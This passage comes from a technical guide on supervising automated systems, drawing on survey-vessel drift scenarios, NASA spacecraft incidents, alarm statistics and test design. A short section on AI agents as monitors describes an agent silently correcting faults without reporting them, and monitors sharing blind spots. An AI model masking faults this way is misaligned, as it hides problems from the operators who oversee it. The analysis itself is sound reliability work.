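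This is a concept rather than a trial. It divides the work sensibly because the pilot does not have to plan a diversion while managing the fuel. But both people learn of the leak from the same software, and neither is assigned to question its diagnosis. If the fuel were escaping from an engine's supply line, as on Air Transat Flight 236, the open valve could later expose the right side's fuel to the leak too. The dispatcher would be a better check if they independently located the leak from the fuel figures.

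### From 80 experts to four astronauts

NASA faces an extreme version of the staffing question. Specialists on the ground do most of the fault-finding for the International Space Station, but radio signals can take 20 minutes to travel between Earth and a spacecraft bound for Mars. At that distance, astronauts who reported a problem would wait at least 40 minutes for an answer.

On 11 December 2013, a pump that circulated ammonia through one of the station's two external cooling loops shut itself down because the loop had become too cold. This put roughly half the station's equipment at risk of overheating. An alarm sounded at once, so the anomaly was not gradual, but it was causally complex because a problem elsewhere in the loop had caused the pump to stop.

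*Extreme Problem Solving II*, by Parisi, McTigue and colleagues, reconstructs the response. More than 80 experts in 22 disciplines were supporting the station. The controller for the cooling system began to investigate, and others worked out how the failure would affect their own equipment. Mission control told the astronauts to carry on with their normal work. Within minutes, one group had started the procedure for restarting the pump, while others chose which systems to move to backup cooling and which to switch off.

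Half an hour later, the loop was still colder than it should have been. Controllers had commanded a valve to send all the fluid around the radiator, but the temperature suggested that the valve had not done so. Engineers in a separate room reviewed the valve's history and manufacturing records, which were available only on the ground. Replacing the pump module fixed the problem but took two spacewalks. Wu and Vera (2020) report in *Capability considerations for enhancing safety on long duration crewed missions* that the whole response took 14 days of round-the-clock support, and that an anomaly of this kind can occupy up to 150 people.

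Parisi and colleagues then moved the same events to a spacecraft on its way to Mars with four people on board.

In the first half hour, the crew would face more than 30 alarms from several systems, or about one a minute. They would have to work out what had failed and which equipment was heating up. On the station, each specialist could concentrate on one system. If four astronauts divided the alarms among themselves, they would have about eight each, and they would still have to compare what they found to see that a single failure had caused them all.

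Ground controllers would not send commands based on old readings, so the crew would have to diagnose the fault by testing the valve themselves. If they wrongly believed the valve had obeyed the command to bypass the radiator, they might think the loop was safe while dangerously cold fluid flowed through it. That fluid could freeze a heat exchanger and cause an ammonia leak. The survey vessel's chart is misleading in the same way.

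**Intervention.** Equipment would overheat if the pump stayed off, but the loop might freeze if the pump ran. The crew would have to begin restarting the pump almost immediately while also switching off equipment, tasks that separate teams on the ground did in parallel. Later, the crew would have to replace the pump on a spacewalk without real-time guidance from Earth.

The replay is a timeline on paper, and no astronauts took part. Parisi and colleagues call their version of the first two hours optimistic because the crew makes every decision correctly and in time. The timeline is therefore a useful list of what four people would have to get right, but it gives no estimate of how often they would.

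*Extreme Problem Solving*, an earlier paper by McTigue, Parisi and colleagues from the same group, counts 67 high-priority anomalies on the station from 2002 to 2019. Of these, 18, or about one a year, involved the station's own systems and required urgent diagnosis. If a Mars spacecraft had the same rate, the chance of at least one such urgent case on a seven-month outward journey would be about 44%. The real rate could be lower, because the spacecraft would be smaller than the station, or higher, because nobody could send it spare parts.

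McTigue and colleagues also report that the ground experts have more than 600 years of console experience in total, or over seven years each. Four astronauts cannot acquire that much experience in training. The paper argues that software could help the astronauts watch data and recognise patterns but could not replace the experts. That judgement was about the technology of around 2021, so it is weak evidence about what current AI systems could contribute.

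Gradual anomalies may be the easiest to leave to people far away. *Supporting Crew Autonomy in Deep Space Exploration* (Wu and Vera, 2019) reports on a NASA meeting that set aside faults slow enough that the crew could confidently wait for help from the ground. On the survey vessel, the time margin is 81 minutes from the earliest reasonable detection, so an expert's answer that took 40 minutes to arrive would still leave 41 minutes to act. Specialists who watched the readings themselves, even with a 20-minute delay, might notice a slow trend before a busy crew did.

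The main weakness of this arrangement is that the crew may be wrongly confident that a fault can wait. In the simulator experiment, ice built up slowly, and the autopilot's corrections masked its effects until the aircraft was about to stall. Before deciding to leave a fault for later, the crew needs to know how much more the automation can correct, which they can't tell from a steady reading.

### The loss of Lewis

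NASA's small Earth-observation satellite Lewis reached orbit on 23 August 1997, and its operators lost contact with it three days later. According to NASA's *Lewis Spacecraft Mission Failure Investigation Board Final Report* (1998), the contractor, TRW, had decided to run the satellite with a single ground crew to save money. The crew worked long shifts, and nobody was on duty at night.

The mission required one image per working day. Between shifts, an automatic safe mode was supposed to keep the solar panels facing the Sun for at least 72 hours. TRW therefore sized the crew for routine work and relied on automation for everything else, including the first days in orbit, when a satellite's behaviour is least familiar.

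On the morning of 25 August, the crew lost contact with Lewis for about three hours. When they regained contact, Lewis was out of control and had used 43% of its battery charge. The crew restored it to safe mode, watched it for four hours and stopped work for the night, leaving it unattended for about 12 hours.

The safe mode steered with a gyroscope that could not sense rotation around the axis pointing at the Sun. A small imbalance in the thrusters probably started such a rotation, which grew unnoticed and then spread to an axis that the system controlled. The thrusters fired more and more to correct it, until the computer classified them as malfunctioning and disabled them. Lewis settled into a spin with its solar panels edge-on to the Sun.

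The spin began when ground stations could have contacted the satellite, but the crew had not yet returned to work. By the time they discovered the spin, the battery had lost 72% of its charge. They had one more contact, of about five minutes, and hurriedly prepared a recovery plan for it. They sent three commands to slow the spin but addressed two of them incorrectly.

NASA's board concluded that the single shift had prevented anyone from recognising the spin in time. A night crew might have seen the thrusters working unusually hard before the computer disabled them, much as a survey operator might see a growing rudder angle. That is an inference, and it assumes the crew would have known what to look for. No ground station was available for seven hours of the night, so a second crew would have had no data to watch during those hours.

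More operators would not have repaired the safe mode, which TRW had tested in a simulation without a thruster imbalance. By the evening of 25 August, the crew had seen three serious anomalies, and NASA's board thought any one of them justified declaring an emergency. Declaring one would have brought in more ground stations and more people, so the crew was small partly because it did not ask for help. NASA's managers learned of the single shift only after the satellite was lost, because TRW's proposal had described the arrangement vaguely.

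### The interruption of SOHO

The Solar and Heliospheric Observatory (SOHO), a joint project of NASA and the European Space Agency (ESA), had a larger team and had operated successfully for two years when controllers lost contact with it on 25 June 1998. The joint investigation, NASA/ESA (1998), found that the ground team had caused the loss and that nothing on the spacecraft had failed.

The SOHO spacecraft used one gyroscope, Gyro A, to control its roll in an emergency and another, Gyro B, to detect excessive roll. The team had changed a sequence of commands to stop Gyro A and reduce wear, but left out the command to restart it when needed. Another sequence left Gyro B on a setting that exaggerated its roll readings twentyfold. On the evening of 24 June, a false reading from Gyro B put the spacecraft into safe mode.

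The team found and corrected the setting on Gyro B but did not notice that Gyro A had stopped. When they began the recovery, the computer used Gyro A's readings and fired the thrusters to correct a roll that did not exist. This spun the spacecraft and sent it back into safe mode. Gyro A now showed no roll, while Gyro B correctly showed some. The flight operations manager and an engineer from the manufacturer decided that Gyro B was faulty, and the team switched it off. Within two hours of the second safe mode, the thrusters had spun SOHO out of control.

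The investigators found much evidence that the team was overloaded. Operators were doing in one continuous sequence the work they used to spread over separate day shifts, with no extra staff and no spare time. Only two people on site, one from ESA and one from the manufacturer, knew the spacecraft's design well. When the second emergency began, the manufacturer's engineer was also investigating a disagreement between two simulators and helping a scientist with an instrument. The NASA director responsible for overall technical direction spent less than a tenth of his time on SOHO, and the post had changed hands five times.

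Thin staffing contributed less to other parts of the failure. Nobody had independently reviewed the changed commands, an oversight that a team of any size can make. Two people agreed on the wrong diagnosis, so the group needed a second line of evidence more than another opinion. The thrusters were firing while Gyro A showed no movement, and anyone who compared the readings could have noticed the contradiction. The rules also required a formal review before the team declared a key component faulty, but nobody convened one.

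Most importantly, the team hurried. Engineers had designed the safe mode to last at least 48 hours so that people could work out what was wrong, but the team began the recovery about two hours after the first emergency and almost immediately after the second. The safe mode was unstable with Gyro A stopped, so the team could not have relied on the full 48 hours. But they could have seen that Gyro A was not spinning from the readings that the computer had stored just before the first emergency. According to the investigators, the team had more than five hours in which checking this would have prevented the loss. Pausing to check those readings could have made up for much of the shortage of people.

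Engineers later recovered SOHO. The SOHO Re-Certification Board's *Conclusions and Recommendations* (December 1998) called for more staff and stronger management, but the spacecraft's later history supports using fewer people. Olive (2025) reports that a reduced flight team has run SOHO since NASA and ESA automated its routine operations in 2007, with thruster manoeuvres planned months in advance. The spacecraft has survived, although one success is not enough to measure the risk of using a smaller team. Unlike the 1998 team, the current team has time to prepare difficult work instead of doing it on a compressed schedule.

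### Busy days and tired people

Both spacecraft teams could manage an ordinary day. The US Navy had a similar experience with its Littoral Combat Ship, a small warship for coastal waters designed for a core crew of 40. The people needed for aircraft and special missions would bring the total to about 88, compared with more than 200 on the Navy's older frigates. After a series of breakdowns and crew errors, reviews found that 40 people were too few to operate the ship safely without overwork, and the Navy raised the number to 70 in 2016 (Wu and Vera, 2020).

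Nita Shattuck, of the Naval Postgraduate School, modelled the crew's workload to find out why. Planners usually set crew sizes by the average workload, so she compared three versions of life on board. In the first, which had only planned work and regular interruptions, people on watch already worked 2.6 hours a day more than the Navy's standard allowed. The second added irregular interruptions, and the third, which was the most realistic, also added rare emergencies that occupied everyone for 12 to 24 hours. In the third version, about 30 people went more than 40 hours without sleep, and the crew could keep up only the most critical watches.

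That last result matters most for silent faults, because an emergency takes people away from monitoring just when the equipment is under strain, and a second fault could grow unnoticed. Shattuck's figures come from a model, and the ships also had poor interfaces, inadequate training and unreliable engines, so crew size was one of several causes of their problems.

Fatigue can also build up without an emergency. The gravitational-wave software ran through an observing campaign from May 2023 to November 2025, with breaks. Each week an experienced leader, an intermediate member and a trainee were responsible for it. Adhicary and colleagues report that night-time alerts and long repairs tired them, and that constant messages wore them down even in quiet periods. Some people knew more than others, so the time to diagnose a problem varied from shift to shift. People disagreed about which problems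 were urgent, and documentation fell behind in busy weeks, when the next shift would need it most.

The arrangement still worked well by its own measures, with an effective uptime of 98% in the first two parts of the campaign. Adhicary and colleagues did not measure fatigue or compare their rota with another. The rota had three people, but one of them was learning, so an owner should not count all three as cover for the current shift. The trainee was still worth having, because a team whose members only watch the automation will eventually lose the people who understand it.

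The size of the team determines how often each person is on call. With three people on duty each week, each member of a team of nine is on call one week in three, and each member of a team of six every other week. Cutting the team from nine to six saves a third of the staff cost and keeps the same number on duty, but each remaining person is on call 50% more often.

### Fixing the number

One way for an authority to set the number of people needed is to fix a ratio of machines to operators, such as the usual US limit of one small civil drone per pilot. A ratio is easy to enforce, but it doesn't account for how much work each machine causes or whether the operator looks at the right things. For example, a person supervising one vessel while doing a demanding sonar job could check its position less often than a person supervising four vessels with nothing else to do.

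NASA's safety requirements for crewed spacecraft specify a capability instead. The "space system" must be able to use data on its own health to help resolve anomalies, and NASA defines that system to include everything on the ground that works with the spacecraft. A crew of four can therefore comply with the help of a large mission control. Wu and Vera point out that when mission control cannot help in the first hour, more of the capability has to be on board. A requirement of this kind should also state how soon each capability must be available.

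A third approach, recommended by a 2017 US Navy review, is to measure the actual workload of ships' crews periodically and after every upgrade, and to set crew sizes with some spare capacity for rest, training and extra duties. This suits gradual anomalies best, because the work around an automated system tends to grow in small steps that nobody treats as a staffing decision. Measured workload leaves out any checks that operators have stopped making, so the owner has to add time for those checks, based on a plan of what operators should be doing.

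For the survey station, such a plan would set the limit at four vessels. With four, routine work and position checks leave the operator about seven free minutes an hour, which is enough for an ordinary day but not for a 40-minute diagnosis. The station therefore needs a second operator on call, though not necessarily in the room. If vessels drift independently, once in 1,000 hours each, the chance that one of the other three starts to drift during those 40 minutes is 0.2%, and that vessel would take more than an hour and a half to reach a shoal. A backup who arrived within half an hour would usually be in time.

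That reasoning fails if the drift has a shared cause. A bad satellite correction could send all four vessels off their lines at once, and one operator would then have four drifting vessels and the same 100 minutes. So before diagnosing the first vessel, the operator should check the position of at least one other. If that vessel is also off its line, the operator should stop the whole fleet and call everyone on the list.

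## Choosing alarms, displays and software aids

With four vessels, the survey operator has about seven free minutes an hour after routine requests and position checks. Any aid the owner adds has to fit into that time or take over some of the work. It also has to address a weak link in the chain. Better diagnostic software, for example, doesn't help an operator who never opens the position display.

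| What goes wrong | Aid | What the aid depends on |
|---|---|---|
| The autopilot corrects for a fault and so hides it | Display of rudder angle, or a control that moves with the autopilot | The autopilot can sense the fault |
| The operator forgets earlier checks | Chart of position errors over time | A fixed reference for normal |
| Each reading is too weak to decide on | Cumulative-sum alarm | Frequent, independent checks |
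| The operator has been busy with something else | List of changes since the last look | Time to read the list |
| The operator cannot find the cause | Diagnostic software | A model that includes the fault |

None of these aids would reveal the vessel's drift using only the autopilot's own position estimate, so the owner should first ask which measurements each aid uses.

### Displays that replace memory

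The software that astronauts used to manage the space station's water analyser included a good example of a trend display. In *Demonstrating Autonomous Mission Operations Onboard the International Space Station*, Frank, Iverson and colleagues describe charts that plotted many of the sensor readings, each over a shaded band showing that sensor's past readings. Each chart came with a note on what it should look like if the analyser was working properly. With the bands and notes, an astronaut who had never seen a healthy run could judge the current one.

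A survey station could plot each position error against a band of 60 m either side of zero, which would contain about 95% of the readings from a healthy vessel. The chart has to cover many hours, because an error growing at 0.3 m a minute increases by only 18 m in one hour, which the noise would hide, but by 180 m in ten. The band also has to stay centred on zero, since a band centred on the last few readings would follow the drift, as the operator's memory does.

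People who check a system only occasionally need more than a chart. *Intelligent Control of Life Support for Space Missions*, by Schreckenghost, Thronesbery and colleagues, describes automated air and water recycling at NASA's Johnson Space Center. During a year-long water test, one engineer at a time supervised the system remotely, checking it three or four times a day. The developers found that supervisors needed a summary of trends in production and consumption, the intended and actual effects of each control action, and past anomalies and how they were resolved. They learned this from running the system and did not measure whether the summaries helped anyone detect a fault.

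### A cumulative-sum alarm

A chart still leaves the operator to decide when a run of slightly high readings amounts to a drift. Software can make that decision with the running sum that Gai used to model pilots. Suppose it matches the sonar image to charted features on the seabed once a minute, and so obtains a position check that doesn't rely on the navigation computer. After each check, it does the following:

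1. Divide the position error by 30 m, the standard deviation of the noise.
2. Subtract 0.5, which is half the size of the shift the alarm is looking for (30 m, or one standard deviation).
3. Add the result to the running sum, and reset the sum to zero if it is negative.
4. Sound the alarm if the sum has reached a threshold, here 6.

The table follows six invented readings that begin 11 minutes into the drift, when the sum happens to be zero.

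| Minute | Reading | Divided by 30 m | After subtracting 0.5 | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 45 m | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 12 | 0 m | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 13 | 60 m | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 14 | 60 m | 2.0 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| 15 | 30 m | 1.0 | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| 16 | 75 m | 2.5 | 2.0 | 6.0 |

The alarm sounds at minute 16, when the vessel is 48 m off. No reading exceeded 75 m, so the two-reading rule would not yet have stopped the vessel. The reading of 0 m lowered the sum, but the earlier readings still counted toward it.

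A higher threshold delays the alarm but makes false alarms rarer. The delays below leave out noise, which would move the alarm a few minutes earlier or later. The false-alarm figures come from a standard approximation and assume that the noise in each check is independent of the noise in the others.

| Threshold | Alarm sounds | Average time between false alarms on one vessel |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Minute 14 | 6 hours |
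| 6 | Minute 16 | 43 hours |
| 8 | Minute 18 | 320 hours |
| 10 | Minute 19 | 2,400 hours |

These figures cover drift in one direction. A second sum for the other direction would halve the times between false alarms.

Raising the threshold from 6 to 10 delays the alarm by three minutes and removes 98% of the false alarms. The vessel has until minute 95, so the choice looks easy. The alarm also detects the slower drift of 0.3 m a minute, because it compares each reading with a fixed position instead of with recent readings. With a threshold of 6, it sounds after roughly 80 minutes, when the vessel is about 25 m off.

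Real noise, however, is seldom independent. If the software checks against a feature charted 20 m out of place, the sum rises by about 0.17 with each check even on a healthy vessel, and reaches 6 in about 27 minutes. Raising the threshold to 10 only delays this false alarm to about 50 minutes. The owner should therefore count false alarms in normal operation before trusting the table, and correct the chart before raising the threshold.

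At a station without such software, the operator can keep the sum on paper. If the operator checks every 20 minutes, the same rule usually triggers an alarm between minutes 45 and 65, with about one false alarm per vessel every 860 hours.

### How many alarms are real

Suppose that, with chart errors and other disturbances, the alarm sounds falsely once in 50 hours on each vessel. It catches 95% of drifts in time, and a vessel starts to drift once in 1,000 hours. Over 1,000 hours, the operator can expect 0.95 real alarms and 20 false ones. The share of alarms that are real is:

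0.95 / (0.95 + 20) = 4.5%

Healthy hours are so much more common than drifts that even a small false-alarm rate makes most alarms false, although the alarm catches 95% of drifts. Catching every drift would raise the share of alarms that are real to only 4.8%. Cutting false alarms to one in 500 hours would raise it to 32%.

An operator who spends 40 hours a week watching four vessels would hear about three false alarms a week and a real one every six or seven weeks. When alarms are usually false, people tend to respond more slowly or stop responding. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect. It may be why the officers of the *Royal Majesty* ignored the letters on their GPS receiver, and false alarms also slowed the maritime students in Kerstholt and Passenier's experiment.

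An alarm that people ignore can leave the station worse off than no alarm. Without one, an operator who checks every 20 minutes and stops a suspect vessel before diagnosing it has an 80% chance of recognising the drift in time. Suppose the operator comes to rely on the alarm and checks only once an hour, which gives a 42% chance. If they also respond to only half of the alarms, the alarm catches 47.5% of drifts. If the two chances are independent, the combined chance is:

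1 − (0.58 × 0.525) = 70%

With a response to every alarm, it would be 97%.

The operator can respond to every alarm if the response is short. After an alarm, the chance of a drift is only 4.5%, which is too low to justify recalling the vessel but easily justifies a one-minute check against a different mark. A reading of 75 m multiplies the odds of a drift by about 20, raising the chance to about 49%, and a second such reading raises it to 95%. False alarms occur every 12.5 hours across the fleet, so these checks take very little time.

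### What an aid costs in attention

Aids that list changes take more time to use, and two sets of experiments gave conflicting results about when they help. Van der Kleij, Hueting and Schraagen (2018), in *Change detection support for supervisory controllers of highly automated systems*, tested such an aid on a simulated vessel that a computer held in position at sea. Twenty-two students watched nine changing numbers, such as wind strength, thruster power and distance from the set position. After about two minutes, a loud alarm sounded, and the students had to choose one of six responses, from "OK" to "Detach". In some scenarios, an unrelated attention task kept them away from the display until the alarm. The aid drew an arrow beside any number that had risen or fallen by more than a set amount within five seconds, and the arrow stayed on the screen.

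| | Correct responses without the aid | Correct responses with the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Interrupted | 58% | 78% |
| Not interrupted | 80% | 70% |

The aid clearly helped students who had been interrupted. They also answered about 2.5 seconds faster with it and rated their effort lower, 67 instead of 79 on a scale of 0 to 150. The paper's conclusion about effort is the opposite of what its results show. The drop from 80% to 70% among students who had not been interrupted could be chance, though some complained that the arrows distracted them. Each student faced only three scenarios of each kind.

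An alarm prompted every response, so the experiment tested how well people regained awareness of the situation and could not show whether they would have noticed the problem unprompted. The aid would also miss a gradual anomaly such as the survey vessel's drift, which is only 25 cm in five seconds. To catch that drift, the software would have to compare each current value with the value when the operator last looked, or with a fixed reference.

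The other experiments tested CHEX (Change History EXplicit), a table beside a radar display that logs every change in the aircraft on it. Earlier studies had found that CHEX helped people whose only task was to report changes. *Supporting dynamic change detection* describes an experiment in which 51 students used the radar display to defend a simulated warship, about half of them with CHEX. The students had to classify aircraft, judge how soon the hostile ones would arrive and shoot them down, while also noticing when an aircraft turned hostile.

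Students with CHEX missed 14.9% of these critical changes and students without it missed 13.2%, a difference that could be chance. But those with CHEX missed more of the changes they had looked at, and hostile aircraft hit their ship more often. Looking at an aircraft's row in the table counted as looking at the change, so in some of these misses people may have seen an entry without understanding what it meant. Students with CHEX also rated their mental load higher, at 7.2 out of 10 compared with 6.3 without the tool.

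In a second experiment, 39 other students had only to report the changes. Those with CHEX missed fewer changes, responded faster and rated their mental load lower. They looked at the table for 11.5% of the time, compared with 2.4% in the first experiment. Students in the first experiment had used the table as little at the start as at the end, so the researchers doubt that a cry-wolf effect discouraged them. The students more likely had no attention to spare for it.

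The results show that an aid helps when a person has time to use it. The interrupted students in the 2018 experiment came back to a single task, while the students defending the ship had three other tasks throughout. The results conflict for people who watched continuously and did nothing else, since CHEX helped them but the arrows did not. Perhaps people could follow nine numbers without help but not a radar screen full of moving aircraft.

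CHEX also took a lot of effort to read. Each four-minute scenario contained 33 changes, only eight of them critical, and the table did not distinguish these from the rest. Its designers could have put the important changes first or marked them on the radar itself, but software that ranks changes will sometimes rank them wrongly.

If a similar log for the four survey vessels produced 60 entries an hour and each took ten seconds to read, the operator would need ten minutes an hour to read it but has only seven to spare. Taking the other three minutes from the 12 spent on position checks would lengthen the check interval from 20 to about 27 minutes and lower the chance of recognising the drift in time from 80% to 70%. To get back to 80%, the operator would have to use the log to recognise a third of the drifts missed with the less frequent checks. A log that opens only when the operator returns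 from another job would take less time to read and would suit the situation in which van der Kleij and colleagues found a benefit.

### NASA's fault-management trials

The seven-month trial on the space station tested diagnostic software on real equipment with a working crew. After each run of about three hours on the water analyser, the software compared the readings with past healthy runs and with a model of how the analyser works. It then showed the astronauts whether anything looked wrong and recommended what to do. The astronauts gave mission control their own assessment.

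The astronauts judged 14 of 15 runs correctly, and their one error was calling a faulty run normal. Only four runs were faulty, so someone who called every run normal would have been right 11 times. Catching three of four faults is consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from about 20% to 99%, so four faults are too few to estimate precisely how often a crew would miss one.

The published success rate of 88% for crew and software together needs similar care. Frank and colleagues do not show how they combined the two, and one program, the detector that looked for unusual readings, also scored 88% by itself, with 52 of 59 runs judged correctly. Flight controllers agreed with five of its ten warnings, and it gave no warning about two runs that the analyser had aborted.

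The diagnostic program detected all four faults that occurred but found the right cause of only two. In one of the misdiagnosed cases, a container of chemical buffer was bad. The developers had never thought of this failure, so the program's model did not include it. The program recommended checking for water leaks, and the crew made the same wrong recommendation. In the other case, a failure elsewhere had made the cabin hot, but the program attributed the fault to the analyser's own chiller. It had no access to the cabin temperature, although a note in another part of the software mentioned a hot cabin as a possible cause.

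The trial showed that the software could make some diagnoses easier. When the software was first used, an astronaut correctly identified an underfilled sample bag and told mission control what to do next, without the back-and-forth questions of earlier cases. But the crew spent at most ten minutes a week on the experiment and knew when to judge each run. Nobody tested whether they would notice a slow fault while busy with something else, or how well they would have done without the software.

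NASA's Advanced Caution and Warning System covers far more faults. Frank reports that it monitors about 2,500 measurements from the Orion crew capsule and can identify about 3,500 failure modes, from bad sensors to the loss of major components. Frank and Aaseng explain how it works in *Transitioning Autonomous Systems Technology Research to a Flight Software Environment*. The system first discards implausible readings, then tests the rest and marks each result as pass, fail or unknown. A table links the tests to possible failures, and the software searches for the failure that best explains the pattern of results. It then lists the equipment that the failure has disabled and the equipment that one more failure would disable.

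This software can save an operator much of the work of tracing many symptoms to one cause. Whether it catches a gradual anomaly depends on its tests. For example, an engineer can filter out momentary noise by requiring three failed tests in a row before the software reports a failure. With a limit of 60 m, three position errors of 59 m would all pass and add nothing to the count of failures, while the cumulative sum would rise by 4.4. The software accepts more complicated tests than a limit, so an engineer could use a cumulative sum as a test.

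NASA tested the system by adding fault signatures to recorded data from Orion's normal operation. Flight controllers thought that, with enough training, it would help them understand failures faster. These tests are useful for checking the software's logic, but they covered only faults that people had already thought of, and the controllers' opinion does not show how many real faults they would catch.

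A trial on live data can also leave detection untested if nothing fails. According to Tech Briefs' *Diagnostic Models for Failure Analysis and Operations*, a NASA prototype monitored the Ares I-X rocket before its launch in October 2009, but nothing it monitored failed. It gave a few false alarms, mostly because one of its programs had learned what was normal from the Space Shuttle. A survey station could have the same problem if it trained an alarm on one class of vessel and installed it on another.

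### AI agents as monitors

All this software depends on people to describe the faults or supply examples of normal behaviour, and then to act on the result. In *Agentic AI for Autonomous Anomaly Management in Complex Systems*, Vatankhah Barenji and Khoshgoftar (2025) propose handing the whole job to AI agents built on large language models, which they argue could combine knowledge from several fields and outperform people in speed and accuracy. Such an agent would gather data from many sources, detect an anomaly, work out its cause and intervene. Human experts now finish these tasks, even where software helps with the first steps.

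That is a prediction, since the paper reviews published work and does not test an agent on a running system. It is still reasonable for causally complex anomalies, where the engineer who sees the symptoms is often not the one who can recognise the cause. An agent with access to the traffic figures, the backup schedule and the list of recent changes might have found the full network link in Grayson's web incident in much less than an hour.

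Gradual anomalies are harder to detect with software that learns what is normal from data. Vatankhah Barenji and Khoshgoftar describe "collective" anomalies, in which each reading looks normal but the group does not. A slow drift is often one of these. Many learning methods assume that most of their training data is healthy. If the owner retrains such a system every week on the latest readings, it learns to treat a months-long drift as normal. Keeping a fixed set of readings from a period known to be healthy would prevent this.

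An agent that can intervene may also mask a fault, as an autopilot does. If it corrects a vessel's course whenever the sonar strips fail to line up, without reporting it, the operator sees good data until the corrections stop working. The operator should therefore see how often the agent intervenes and how large its corrections are.

A more basic risk is that the agent and the system it monitors share a blind spot. They may read the same faulty sensor, or their developers may have trained them on similar data. Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of faults. If their misses are independent, 1% of faults get past both. If half of each monitor's misses come from a shared blind spot, about 5.3% do. A second verdict also adds no protection if it follows the first. The astronauts and their diagnostic program both gave the wrong answer about the buffer container, although they did not share a sensor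 fault.

In Bowden and colleagues' 2025 air traffic experiment, which used simpler software than an AI agent, highlighting lowered the miss rate by 8 percentage points when it kept working and raised it by 15 when it failed along with the main automation. If those figures held elsewhere, the aid would cause more misses than it prevented once more than about a third of the main system's failures (8 in 23) also disabled the aid.

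At the survey station, an agent that read the chart, the autopilot's log and the planned route would find that they agreed perfectly while the vessel drifted towards the shoal. To detect the drift, the agent would need to compare the raw sonar images with the charted positions of the wrecks, without using the navigation computer's estimate to identify the wreck in the images.

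## Testing the arrangement and stating what it can be trusted to do

If an operator checks each vessel every 20 minutes, has a 50% chance of recognising the drift at each check, and stops a suspect vessel before diagnosing it, the calculated chance of catching the drift in time is 80%. The check interval and the 50% chance are both assumptions. Before relying on the result, the owner should give real operators a drifting vessel during ordinary work and count how many stop it.

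### Setting up the test

An operator who catches a fast drift may miss a slow one, so the test needs faults with different drift rates and different degrees of masking. The survey station could use these:

| Fault | Where the operator can see it | Last moment to start stopping the vessel |
|---|---|---|
| Position estimate drifts 3 m a minute | Position checks | Minute 95 |
| Position estimate drifts 0.3 m a minute | Position checks, over several watches | Minute 995 |
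| Steering gear wears and the autopilot compensates | Rudder angle from about minute 30, track from minute 150 | Minute 155 |
| A bad satellite correction moves all four vessels 3 m a minute | Position checks on every vessel | Minute 95 |

The slow drift reaches only 72 m in a four-hour watch, so the operator on duty when it starts never sees an error of 90 m. A fair test lasts nearly 17 hours and includes four handovers, so it tests the log as well as the operators.

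The test should run in a simulator, because a real vessel could run aground. The operator works a full watch with the usual sonar data and route changes, and with only the planned crew. A backup who would be at home under the plan should also be at home during the test. The fast drift takes 100 minutes to reach the danger limit, so it has to begin by minute 140 of a four-hour watch. The start time should vary between watches so that operators can't learn when to expect the drift.

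The tester should record separately when the operator reports that something is wrong, when they name the right cause and when they act. Suppose 20 operators each meet the fast drift once, with these invented results:

| Step | Operators who managed it by minute 95 | Plausible range for all operators |
|---|---|---|
| Reported a problem | 16 of 20 | 56% to 94% |
| Named the right cause | 9 of 20 | 23% to 69% |
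| Began stopping the vessel | 12 of 20 | 36% to 81% |

Four operators noticed the drift in time but did not stop the vessel. A better alarm would not have helped them, but a rule to stop first might have. A single score of 12 out of 20 would have hidden the difference between failing to notice and failing to stop. The tester must also count needless stops on healthy vessels, since an operator who stopped every vessel once an hour would catch every drift.

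### Why people do better in tests

People who know they are in a test expect something to go wrong, so they check more often. If an operator checks every 10 minutes during the test and every 20 minutes afterwards, the test will give a 96% chance of catching the drift when the real chance is 80%.

Some evidence suggests that recent experience of a fault has a similar effect. Beringer and Harris asked their pilots when an autopilot had last failed on them in real flying. Pilots whose last real failure was longer ago responded more slowly to three of the four simulated failures in the first study, with correlations of 0.38 to 0.54. This is a reason to doubt results from people who have just experienced one fault and are waiting for the next, although it doesn't prove that the recent failure made the pilots quicker.

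The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) warns in its guidance on control-room tests that participants may try to excel because they know someone is watching. Test staff may also give away the answer through small cues, so the person sitting with the survey operator should not know when the fault will start.

Speeding up a drift to fit a short test session could make the result wrong in either direction. A tester with only an hour might raise the rate to 9 m a minute so that the drift reaches 300 m in 33 minutes. For an operator who compares each check with the last ten minutes, the gap would then level off at 90 m instead of 30 m. Because 90 m is three times the noise in a single check, the operator would probably notice a drift they would have missed at the original rate. However, they would also have less time to respond.

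### Keeping the fault a surprise

The simplest solution is to give each person only one fault, as Molloy and Parasuraman did in their single-failure experiment, but this requires many operators. A station that staffs one seat day and night employs about five operators, so a test with 59 runs would need people from a dozen stations, all trained on the same equipment.

Decoys let the tester use each person more than once. Van Den Eijkel and colleagues told their pilots that the experiment was about the realism of the simulator, and mixed the four flights of interest with four decoys, two with no fault and two with a blocked air-pressure sensor. Afterwards, only two pilots said they had recognised the engine failure when it recurred, and only one said the same of the icing, so the decoys seem to have hidden the repetition well. But six of the eight flights contained a fault, so the pilots could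 still have been expecting some kind of trouble.

Lowering that expectation takes many fault-free watches. If one watch in five contains a fault, 59 faults require 295 watches, or 1,180 hours. The fault-free watches also show how often operators check and how often they stop a vessel needlessly.

A station can also seed faults during live operation. Software adds a slowly growing offset to the position errors on the operator's screen while the real vessel stays on its line. Five operators who each meet one seeded drift a month will give 60 results a year under real workload and fatigue. The other evidence has to match the false drift, because if the sonar strips still line up perfectly, an attentive operator may correctly conclude that the vessel is fine.

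Seeding has dangers that a simulator doesn't. A seeded drift to the left could cancel a real drift to the right, so that the screen shows no error. Operators may also start to dismiss real faults as tests. Someone else has to watch the unaltered readings throughout, and remove the offset as soon as those readings look wrong or the operator acts. Operators should know that seeding happens and that they must treat every drift as real.

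Seeding also raises the detection rate it is meant to measure, because operators who encounter a drift every month will look for one. If each vessel drifts only once in 20,000 hours, a full-time operator with four vessels encounters a real drift about once every two and a half years. Monthly seeding makes drifts about 30 times as frequent. The higher detection rate is a benefit while the seeding continues, but the owner can't assume it will last after the seeding stops.

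### How many runs are enough

If all 20 operators in a test stop the vessel in time, the result shows with 95% confidence only that the true success rate is above about 86%. At a true rate of 86%, all 20 would still succeed about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰).

A test with no misses supports the claim that the rate is at least *p* if the number of runs, *n*, is large enough that *p*ⁿ is 0.05 or less. The last column shows the number of runs needed if the tester decides in advance to allow one miss.

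| Claimed success rate | Runs with no miss | Runs with one miss allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 22 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

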